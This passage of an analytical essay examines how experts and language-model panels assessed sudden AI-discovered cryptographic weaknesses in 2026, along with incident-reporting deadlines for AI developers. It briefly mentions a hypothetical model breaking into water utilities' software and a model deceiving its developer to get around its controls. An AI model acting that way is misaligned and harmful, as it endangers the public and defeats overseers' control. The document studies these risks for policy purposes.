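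Even a low figure would have been useful. Suppose the experts had put the chance of a destructive earthquake that week at 1 in 200, many times the usual level. Few officials would have evacuated a city for that, but some families might have slept outside after a strong tremor. The figure would also have given the scientists a clear reason to correct the official's statement that there was no danger.

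## How experts assessed sudden AI findings in 2026

In 2026, AI companies began to find flaws in the mathematics that keeps online data secret, and outside cryptographers had to judge at short notice how serious the flaws were. Sceptics could check some of these flaws the same day by running a program, which is not possible with an eruption forecast.

### An attack that anyone could run

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or website is genuine. It was one of nine designs left in a competition held by NIST, the US standards agency, for signatures that would withstand future quantum computers, and it had already been through two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a researcher at the AI company, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, used the model Claude Mythos Preview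 to find a faster attack on HAWK. Finding and verifying the attack took about 60 hours.

For HAWK-256, a small version meant as a target for researchers, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, which makes the attack practical to run. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic's program should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The program computes an equivalent secret key from a public key, signs a message with it and checks the signature with NIST's reference software. Anyone who doubts the attack can test it on a new key, so a vote by twenty experts would add nothing.

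The full-size versions of HAWK were still impractical to break after the attack, which cut the estimated work from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for one and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for the other. The attack was real, but HAWK's designers still had to decide how to respond. They could have doubled the size of its parameters or moved to a more complex kind of lattice, but they decided that either change would make HAWK uncompetitive. They withdrew it on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published. The decision was fairly easy because nobody was using HAWK yet and the designers didn't need anyone else's agreement. If banks had depended on it, somebody would have had to weigh the cost of replacing it against the chance of a better attack.

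The designers also had much more than a day to think, because Anthropic had sent them the attack in June, at least four weeks before publishing it. The secret may not have been very safe during that time. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route.

Anthropic's other main result that day was much harder to check. It concerned AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, which scrambles data in ten rounds. The new attack works on a weakened version with seven rounds and is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it still needs about 2¹⁰⁵ messages encrypted under one key, so nobody can run it. Anthropic's researchers ran the complete attack on a miniature cipher, timed parts of it on the seven-round version and calculated the rest. The model had found the method in a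 week, but two researchers, who weren't cryptographers, needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. Specialists might have been quicker. Matthew Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) draws the same contrast between HAWK, where you can just send people the code, and a subtle speed-up, which needs human experts even when it comes with a computer-checked proof.

The logs in the water case are closer to HAWK, because a second team could run the model against a copy of the utilities' software and see whether it broke in. If the only evidence were a long technical argument that the model could break in, checking it might take a month, and officials would need a probability from experts in the meantime.

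### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

On 16 November, Anthropic privately gave several cryptographers results about lattices, the mathematical objects behind HAWK, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The last two are NIST standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. A practical attack on ML-KEM would have been an emergency. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the standard already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the network of Cloudflare, a large internet company.

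Rumours spread long before any facts did, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, an older encryption method that much of the internet still uses. By 29 November, a new body with 21 members, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), had a website that linked to a "forthcoming" statement. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reports that Steve Weis, who works at Anthropic, had drawn attention to the site on social media and then had to explain that the group was independent of the company. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out the irony that announcing a group meant to give calm advice made the speculation worse. On 30 November, Anthropic released its papers and CIRG published its statement, two weeks after the group's first members had received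 the results.

The factual part of CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) is an estimate of how much computation an attack would take. Anthropic had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack certain lattice problems, but using it against even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. Earlier attacks need vastly fewer operations and are already far beyond practical reach. CIRG used AI models to help find the version of the new attack that needs the fewest operations and estimate how many it would take. Even if they had missed an improvement by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, the attack would still be hopeless, and a panel can answer quickly when the margin is that large.

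The result still worried cryptographers because of how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. For most hard problems in cryptography, adding to n multiplies the number of steps, so an attack might take 2^(n/2) steps. The new attack is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning that for lattices of a fixed rank (the number of components, each of size n), the number of steps grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n, which is much slower once n is large. The table uses invented formulas, with 2^(n/2) steps for the old attack and 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²) for the new one.

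| Size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
| 16,384 | 2⁸¹⁹² | 2³⁹²⁰ |

The new attack has an advantage only when n is very large. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and increase security by adding components rather than increasing n, so the attack doesn't help against them.

Anthropic published its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a theorem's formal statement, but someone still has to check that this statement matches the claim in the paper. Anthropic used AI models for that comparison. Neither check shows how much danger a proved theorem poses to a real system, as Knodel also stresses, so CIRG's cost estimate was needed to assess that danger.

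### From a fact to a forecast and advice

CIRG also wrote that it was "reasonable to expect" improvements to the attack in the near future, but that a key question was whether they would reduce the computation needed to break the standards. In the invented example, if researchers cut the multiplier from 20 to 10, the attack would still take 2⁶⁴⁰ steps at the size the standards use, and nobody would need to do anything. If they cut it to 1, the attack would take 2⁶⁴ steps, and the standards would be in serious trouble. Both would count as improvements, so officials can learn little about the risk from the prediction.

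CIRG could have asked each member for the probability that, by the end of 2027, someone would publish an attack on the smallest version of ML-KEM that needed fewer computing resources than any known in November 2026. Answering would have taken each member perhaps ten minutes, and by 2028 everyone would know the outcome. The spread of the answers would have been as interesting as their average, because the members were most likely to disagree on this question.

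CIRG's main recommendation was to continue the move to post-quantum cryptography. This advice doesn't depend much on the missing probability, because a large quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. Staying with those systems would be worse even if the new attack improved a good deal. CIRG also recommended hedges that make sense to both optimists and pessimists: choosing the highest security level that each application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that organisations can replace a broken scheme quickly.

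The statement also recommends that NIST prioritise standardising more varied alternatives "even at some cost in efficiency", which is less obviously something everyone would agree with. How much efficiency to give up depends on how likely the current standards are to fail and on who bears the burden of slower systems. The statement doesn't record how strongly the members supported this recommendation.

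Neither the statement nor the CIRG website explains how the group chose its members, whether they voted or whether anyone dissented. Otto adds that the website doesn't specify how the group picks incidents or whether it has any formal authority. CIRG wrote that Anthropic had shared the results with "several of us", so perhaps four members checked them and the other 17 trusted those four. This hardly matters for the cost estimate, which other cryptographers can recalculate, but it matters much more for the prediction, which rests on the members' judgement. If most of the 21 were repeating a few colleagues' views, the prediction deserves about as much weight as if those few had made it alone.

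CIRG published no timetable either, so outsiders can't tell how it divided the two weeks between checking the results and agreeing the text. But the next few days show how much early access mattered. On 1 December, one day after the papers came out, Ryan (2026) published a detailed analysis for the security firm Trail of Bits, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. Ryan also concluded that no practical attack existed. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Anthropic had already said in its paper that the attack wasn't practical against ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Ryan expected the full implications for the standards to take "weeks or months to sort out, not days".

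NIST (2026) followed on 3 December with a short statement that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It gave no cost estimate or reasons. CIRG, Ryan and NIST therefore agreed on the fact that officials most needed, but their advice differed:

- Ryan told organisations already using the new standards to do nothing for now, because they might make a mistake if they rushed to change keys. Those still planning to adopt them should watch for further guidance.
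- CIRG told organisations to continue the transition.
- NIST told them to "aggressively accelerate" it, starting with high-risk and critical systems.

Some of the difference comes from the audience each had in mind. Other findings, which the government had first mentioned publicly the day before, may also have influenced NIST.

### Weaknesses that outsiders could not examine

On 2 December, three US government bodies announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". One was the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography.

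Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a few more details in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies didn't disclose the affected algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

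Outside experts had to guess what was broken. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several of their guesses. Most concern RSA and elliptic curves, the two methods that today's web encryption mostly relies on.

| Expert | Stated basis | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Filippo Valsorda, cryptography engineer | the wording of the NSA's guidance | 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought; RSA might be fine for now |
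| Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare | a briefing | assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected |
| Bruce Schneier, security expert | an unnamed source | P-256, a common elliptic curve, is "broken" in the cryptographers' sense, which differs from the everyday one |
| Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA | none given | people are reading too much into the advisories; this is a long-term priority and not an emergency |

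*What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) sets out its reasoning step by step, so readers can at least judge it. Schneier's report seems to confirm that reasoning, but Schneier's source may have had inside knowledge or may just have read Valsorda's widely cited post. Prince first told people not to ignore the news and then, according to Shostack (2026) in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, retreated to telling them to follow the NSA's guidelines. A Delphi exercise among these four would probably have narrowed the range of answers, but it couldn't have supplied the missing evidence. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing their access if they speak out.

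After a briefing from the US, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Lack of access was all that stopped everyone else from checking it.

The government had probably been concerned for some time before it warned the public. A Reuters report, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), cites unnamed sources who said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, and that Anthropic's pause began in October. But the warning still came sooner than the companies had expected, according to an Axios report quoted in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

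Companies have reason to keep the methods secret, because anyone who learned how to attack a system that banks and hospitals still use could do great damage before those institutions replaced it. But a company can sometimes prove that an attack works without revealing the method. Anthropic could have shown that its attack on HAWK worked by asking people for a public key and returning a message signed with the matching secret key. This kind of proof is possible only if the attack is fast enough to run, and it would still reveal which algorithm to study. If a weakness reduces the computation an attack needs but the attack is still impractical, a few trusted outsiders would have to read the mathematics.

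Secrecy may not protect the public for long, because two teams found attacks on HAWK, and Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses of the newer kind. The companies haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, a third laboratory could probably find them too.

### How fast to replace the old systems

Outsiders could be fairly sure that organisations should move to post-quantum cryptography, because CIRG had given good reasons that didn't depend on the secret findings. But without seeing those findings, they couldn't tell how quickly to move. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration will cost far more than a planned one and could take important systems down.

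Suppose a bank could finish in six months instead of three years by spending an extra $20 million, and an attack in the meantime would cost it $400 million. By the rule from the water case, the faster schedule is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than 20/400, or 5 percentage points. "No immediate and widespread threat" could mean a 1% or a 20% chance over those years. The bank needs an estimate of that chance, or at least to know whether informed experts put it above or below 5%. Officials could publish either without naming an algorithm.

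Anthropic and OpenAI moved their migrations up from several years away to the first half of 2027, and will finish their critical systems earlier. They presumably wouldn't pay for that if they thought an attack before 2030 was very unlikely. But they are unusually attractive targets and have plenty of engineers, so a bank could agree with them about the danger and still reasonably take longer.

Vague statements also did harm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week in which seemingly mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the threat, while the price of bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, plunged. CIRG's reassurance on Monday and the NSA's warning on Wednesday concerned different discoveries but were easy to read as contradictory. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, traces much of the earlier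 talk to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had said that the laboratories were almost certainly holding back major results and predicted that some of the algorithms would break cryptosystems already in use.

Access to such research could soon become harder. According to the Reuters report, the NSA is considering rules that would require US security clearances for sensitive AI research on cryptography and give the agency the first look at significant findings. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman defended the government's right to decide "who sees what when". Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the same research. At least five of CIRG's 21 members work at institutions outside the United States, in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany and France. If they couldn't get clearances, a future panel would lose some of the members most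 likely to notice what the Americans had missed.

### The June withdrawal

In June, the US government acted on AI models without waiting for any public expert process. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although a June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

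Of these cases, this one is closest to the decision in the water example, because officials had to choose whether to take a working model away from its users. They had the legal power to do so without proof or consensus. The models returned 19 days later, but that doesn't show that the order was a mistake or that it prevented any harm. The danger may have been real, and someone may have reduced it in the meantime.

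A government that suspends a model first has more time to consult experts about when to restore it. The American rheumatologists voted twice and had an approved draft in 16 days, so even a conventional Delphi panel could have finished within those 19 days. The panel would have needed to see the government's evidence in the first few days, and extra deliberation would have kept the models from their users for longer.

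## Expert and language-model panels on AI risk

The cryptographers who assessed the 2026 findings published no probabilities. Other experts had already made numerical estimates of AI risks, though not under a deadline. Some researchers now think language models could produce such estimates in minutes.

### 272 experts and 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks, from fraud to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three, a dropout rate of 21%. For most questions, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

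For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years, once assuming no new AI-specific precautions and once assuming "pragmatic" ones. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, existing practices | With pragmatic precautions |
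|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Under existing practices, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.

Saeri and colleagues report the final ratings but not how far they had moved since September, so it is unclear how much the later rounds mattered. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers along with the written reasons. At least one then changed a rating of how much responsibility governments and regulators bear. But the questionnaire came pre-filled with each expert's earlier answers, so it was easiest to leave them unchanged. That discourages both herding and changing one's mind for good reasons.

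The study had a consensus threshold only for the five-point ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it. At least 90% of experts had to be within one point of the median, and a minimum share had to choose the median itself (60% according to the methods section, 50% according to the supplement). Among the vulnerability ratings, 81% of those with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable") reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. Part of this gap is arithmetic. The second condition is always met or nearly met when the median is 5, because at least half of the experts must have chosen 5, but a median of 3 doesn't require half of them to have chosen 3.

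### What the probabilities mean

Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarize "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) states that a Delphi supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger". Nobody can check most of these forecasts before 2030, and even then there will be only one outcome for each risk.

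The 24 figures can't be combined into an overall risk either, because the experts gave no joint probability, and Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer one. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the less likely catastrophes happened only alongside the most likely one, the chance would be about 22%.

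The individual figures may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a good track record do. Some experts nominated themselves, and people who study a risk may be unusually worried about it. Forecasting tournaments gave estimates of 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030, but these are hard to compare because at least one tournament counted only disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people.

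The definition of catastrophe causes a similar problem within the study. Of two experts who gave cyberattacks a 20% chance, one might have been thinking of $100 billion in losses and the other of a million deaths. An official would respond to those differently, so an emergency panel should ask about one kind of harm at a time.

The study also offers no recommendations for action, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which precautions would work. The ratings of responsibility come closest to a recommendation, but the researchers consider disagreement about those ratings largely a matter of values, which more data wouldn't settle.

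### Two studies of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Two studies from 2025 addressed narrower questions that are closer to the water case. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop that followed the IDEA protocol. Cybersecurity experts looked at five hacking puzzles from Cybench, a test of AI systems. For each puzzle, they estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware if it had a language model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. The organisers told them that the chance without a model was 25%.

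Each puzzle took 15 minutes. The experts spent seven and a half minutes reading and making a private estimate, five discussing it, and two and a half revising it. Few expert panels work faster, but recruitment was difficult. Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted, but two of those couldn't attend and two more left after an hour. The organisers then excluded another two who had misread the question. This left five people's answers for the last three puzzles, three from one discussion group and two from the other. The table shows their average estimates.

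| Fastest human team's time on the puzzle | Group A, before and after discussion | Group B, before and after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 31%, 28% | 25%, 26% |
| 42 minutes | 44%, 42% | 29%, 28% |
| 123 minutes | 40%, 39% | 30%, 30% |
| 244 minutes | 52%, 58% | 34%, 33% |
| 330 minutes | 70%, 72% | 38%, 38% |

Across 29 pairs of estimates, including those from the two people who left early, the median change was one percentage point. The largest change was on the first puzzle, where one person went from 75% to 30%.

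The two groups saw the same material but gave very different answers on the hardest puzzle. Group A thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model this capable would help them a lot. Group B thought real malware is much messier than a puzzle. The average of the five final answers is 58%, but nobody gave a figure between 38% and 70%.

Most of this gap was already present in the first estimates, before the five minutes of discussion. But by the later puzzles, those first estimates were no longer independent. On the last puzzle, a member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus more on how realistic the puzzle was and less on how hard it was. There were too few people to determine how much of the gap came from members persuading each other and how much from differences they started with. Either way, an official who had convened only one group would have seen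 close agreement and no sign of the other view.

The second study is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which other researchers cite under the name of Steve Barrett, one of its authors. Nine of the 43 experts invited took part. They estimated ten quantities for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, each at five levels of AI capability. They gave a range and written reasons for each of the 50 estimates, held an online discussion, and then made all the estimates again in the same way. The study again used the IDEA protocol, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains. Murray and colleagues write that such a process takes "weeks or months".

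Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they arguably should if everyone has the same information. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another, so some experts took much more account of disagreement than others. The experts differed more over quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, than over probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 100%. When asked how much AI would raise a figure, one expert answered with about a third of the starting value. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

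### Language models in place of the experts

Human experts couldn't have supplied the thousands of estimates needed for all nine scenarios, so Murray and colleagues had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. It also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI system, although the instructions implied that the risk could only stay the same or rise. A second round of answers made little difference to quality, so the researchers used only one round.

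In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) turn this idea into a full Delphi. They give a language model a *persona*, a short description of an expert such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer. Five personas receive the same evidence, and each writes an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons. Another copy of the model acts as mediator and writes the summary between rounds. The final estimate is usually the personas' mean or median.

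The true chance of a ransomware attack is unknown, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the method on the known success rates of various AI systems on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one success rate at a time, showed the personas the rest, and asked for the missing one.

| | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the truth, GPT-5.1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Correlation with the truth, Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
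| Average error, GPT-5.1 (percentage points) | 5.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Average error, Claude Opus 4.1 (percentage points) | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Average error from guessing the mean of the other systems | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |

The estimates were much better than the simple guess, which shows that averaging five personas can give accurate answers. These tests used only one round, so they did not measure whether the mediator and the second round help.

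The personas also judged their own uncertainty poorly. Their ranges contained the true value in 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz hadn't asked for a particular level of confidence, so there is no exact target for comparison. But at 39%, the ranges missed the true value more often than not, which makes them useless as a margin of error on that benchmark.

When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmark, the correlation on Cybench and CyberGym fell from above 0.9 to below zero. Restoring the systems' names brought back most of the accuracy, while describing the benchmark barely helped. So the personas did well largely because the model already had information about roughly how good each system was. In an emergency, it would have much less information about a system released the week before. On CyberGym, the largest errors came where the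 hidden system was better than all the others, as the newest model in an emergency might well be.

### Agreement with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human studies. On the malware puzzles, GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by an average of only 5 percentage points. But the two human groups were almost 17 points apart, so GPT-5.1 was far from Group B, and nobody knows which group was right.

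In the ransomware study, the models' estimates were close to the human experts' for probabilities but not for open-ended counts, such as how many criminals would attack. In the third study, glaciologists had estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea. For 2050, with high warming, both models gave about 65 millimetres and the human experts gave 120. For 2300, one model's estimate was 2.6 times the other's.

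One of the larger gaps between model and human answers in the ransomware study came from a misreading. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that the amount paid is $550,000. The question was about the amount paid, but four of the five personas on each model started from 30% of it, or $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the models' written reasoning. After they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. They could tell something was wrong because they had human answers for comparison. In an emergency there might be none, and eight out of ten personas making the same mistake would look like strong agreement.

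The mediator made this kind of false agreement more likely. Personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round, but by only 0.5 after the mediator's summary. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 after it. On a separate measure, the spread within the panel fell by about a quarter for the human experts, a fifth for GPT-5.1 and three fifths for Claude Opus 4.1. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round answers and by the gap between different models.

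The personas may contribute very little. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" for the malware puzzles, the estimates changed by an average of 3 points for GPT-5.1 and 2 points for Claude Opus 4.1.

### Errors that models share

Asking one model many times removes random variation between its answers but not the mistakes it makes every time. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes, and they often don't. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which 15 small models estimated quantities. Averaging the models' estimates didn't reduce their consistent errors at all, though it would have reduced them by a factor of nearly four if those errors had been independent across models. Models from the same family didn't make noticeably more similar errors than models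 from different families.

Larger models have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the average correlation between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini at 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula for correlated errors, the three models together would count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. This probably overstates the problem, because even perfect forecasters will all be wrong in the same direction when an event with a 10% chance happens, and because the human figures come from other questions.

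Questions with fixed answers avoid that difficulty. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option, so that option often won the vote.

GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 are no longer the newest models. Their successors are probably more accurate, but may not give a panel more independent judgments. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies.

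*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) provides the best evidence for letting models discuss a question. It tested groups of three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which exchanged short messages until they agreed. When the models estimated the number of disks in a jar, the agreed answers had a squared error 16% lower than the average of the same three models' first answers. Discussion also worked better than only seeing one another's numbers. Three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion, which suggests that a panel of personas on a single model may not benefit either.

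The groups also forecast 44 results at the 2026 World Cup. Discussion improved their forecasts for 31 of them, and overall the groups did about as well as a betting market, even though the models had no news from the previous year. But the favourite won 35 of the 44, so this wasn't a hard test of forecasting surprises. Google's model alone beat the mixed groups on both the disks and the football, while Anthropic's beat them at judging research papers, and nobody could have known in advance which model to trust.

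Other forecasting studies also support combining varied models. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that the best combinations were of accurate models that made different errors. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a program that learned weights for 15 models tended to give more weight to models with unusual errors than to those with the best individual scores.

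### Model panels in an emergency

Speed is the obvious reason to use a model panel. Lorenz and Fritz cite an estimate that a three-round Delphi with human experts takes three to four months. A language model should be able to produce ten short answers and a summary in a few minutes, once someone has written the question and the briefing.

Organisers can also easily question a language-model panel again. When Lorenz and Fritz added ice-sheet measurements published after the human study, GPT-5.1's estimates of sea-level rise fell by 11 to 28%. This shows that the answers respond to evidence, though not that they became more accurate. In the water case, organisers could run the panel with and without the claim that a second team had reproduced the attack, to see how much the estimate depends on it. Human experts could answer both versions too, but they would remember their first answer and eventually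 tire.

The strongest objection to using language-model panels in an emergency is that the emergency is likely to involve something new. The models did best when their estimates were close to known figures and when they recognised the systems in question. Neither condition would hold for a sudden capability that nobody expected, and the personas' narrow ranges would give little warning that their estimates were unreliable.

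If the panel runs on the model that caused the incident, any gap in that model's knowledge of water systems would affect both the attack and the assessment. The logs would also contain text that the model had written, which might influence another copy reading it. Little direct evidence exists on how models judge other AI models. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four models that checked the safety of medical AI answers were all more lenient than the stricter of two independent doctors. But the difference was smaller for the more lenient doctor, so the models may just have had lower standards. Agreement between the models wouldn't show that their judgments were correct. When three leading models and three human examiners marked the same law essays in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), the models agreed with one another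 far more than the humans did.

Using another company's model would avoid some of this, but the organisers might have to send a competitor the details of an unpatched flaw. They could instead download a model and run it on their own computers. Two downloadable models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 in Lorenz and Fritz's benchmark tests.

Mixed panels of people and models have had little testing. Lorenz and Fritz cite a 2024 study by Mueller and colleagues in which a model's ratings of future scenarios correlated moderately with human ratings but were too positive. Murray and colleagues divided the work more simply by having one human expert check all of the models' estimates for implausible ones. The cryptographers who assessed the lattice attack also used AI models, but to help with a calculation that other people could check.

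A model panel could be most useful before the human experts start. If organisers had first put the ransom question to five personas, the written reasons would have revealed the ambiguity within minutes, and organisers could have fixed the wording before any expert saw it. They should withhold the models' estimates until the experts have answered, because a precise figure from a computer would strongly anchor the experts' judgments.

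## What must be ready before a panel can answer in 72 hours

A panel can't start work until someone tells it about an incident. New rules require AI developers to report serious incidents to officials, but most of the deadlines are too late for a panel that must answer within three days.

### The reporting clocks

| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | critical safety incident | 72 hours |
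| | imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California's SB 53, since 1 January 2026 | critical safety incident | 15 days |
| | imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

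The New York deadlines come from the law, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). A law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), contrasts them with California's 15 days. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) gives California's 24-hour rule and the EU's five days, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the other two EU deadlines. The EU Code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the binding duties of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's draft guidelines (2025) place incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems under a separate article of the Act. Whether a system is high-risk depends on how people use it.

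New York's reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. In the water case, the tester's logs arrive on Tuesday. Even if the reporting period started then, the report would not be due until Friday, the same day as the panel's advice.

The report would also give the panel very little information. It must include the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. An expert would need the logs to judge whether the model had acted unaided. Reports under the EU Code are fuller and, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), cover the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role, any corrective action and the root cause. But a developer will rarely know the root cause within two days, and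 the next update is not due for another four weeks.

The logs might not trigger any of these reporting deadlines. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights, the files that make up the trained model, has to be reported only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The one exception they found is when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. New York's final law adopted some of California's definitions, so it probably has the same gap. Nobody in the water case has lost their water supply yet, so a panel that relied on these reports might hear nothing until after an attack.

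A panel therefore needs a separate agreement that requires developers to call it in early. Outside testers should be able to call it in too. New York will accept reports from the public, but its office doesn't have to review them.

### Who would convene the experts

The EU already has a standing scientific panel of 60 independent members, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel has the legal power to issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission's AI Office can then demand information, evaluate the model or request safety measures.

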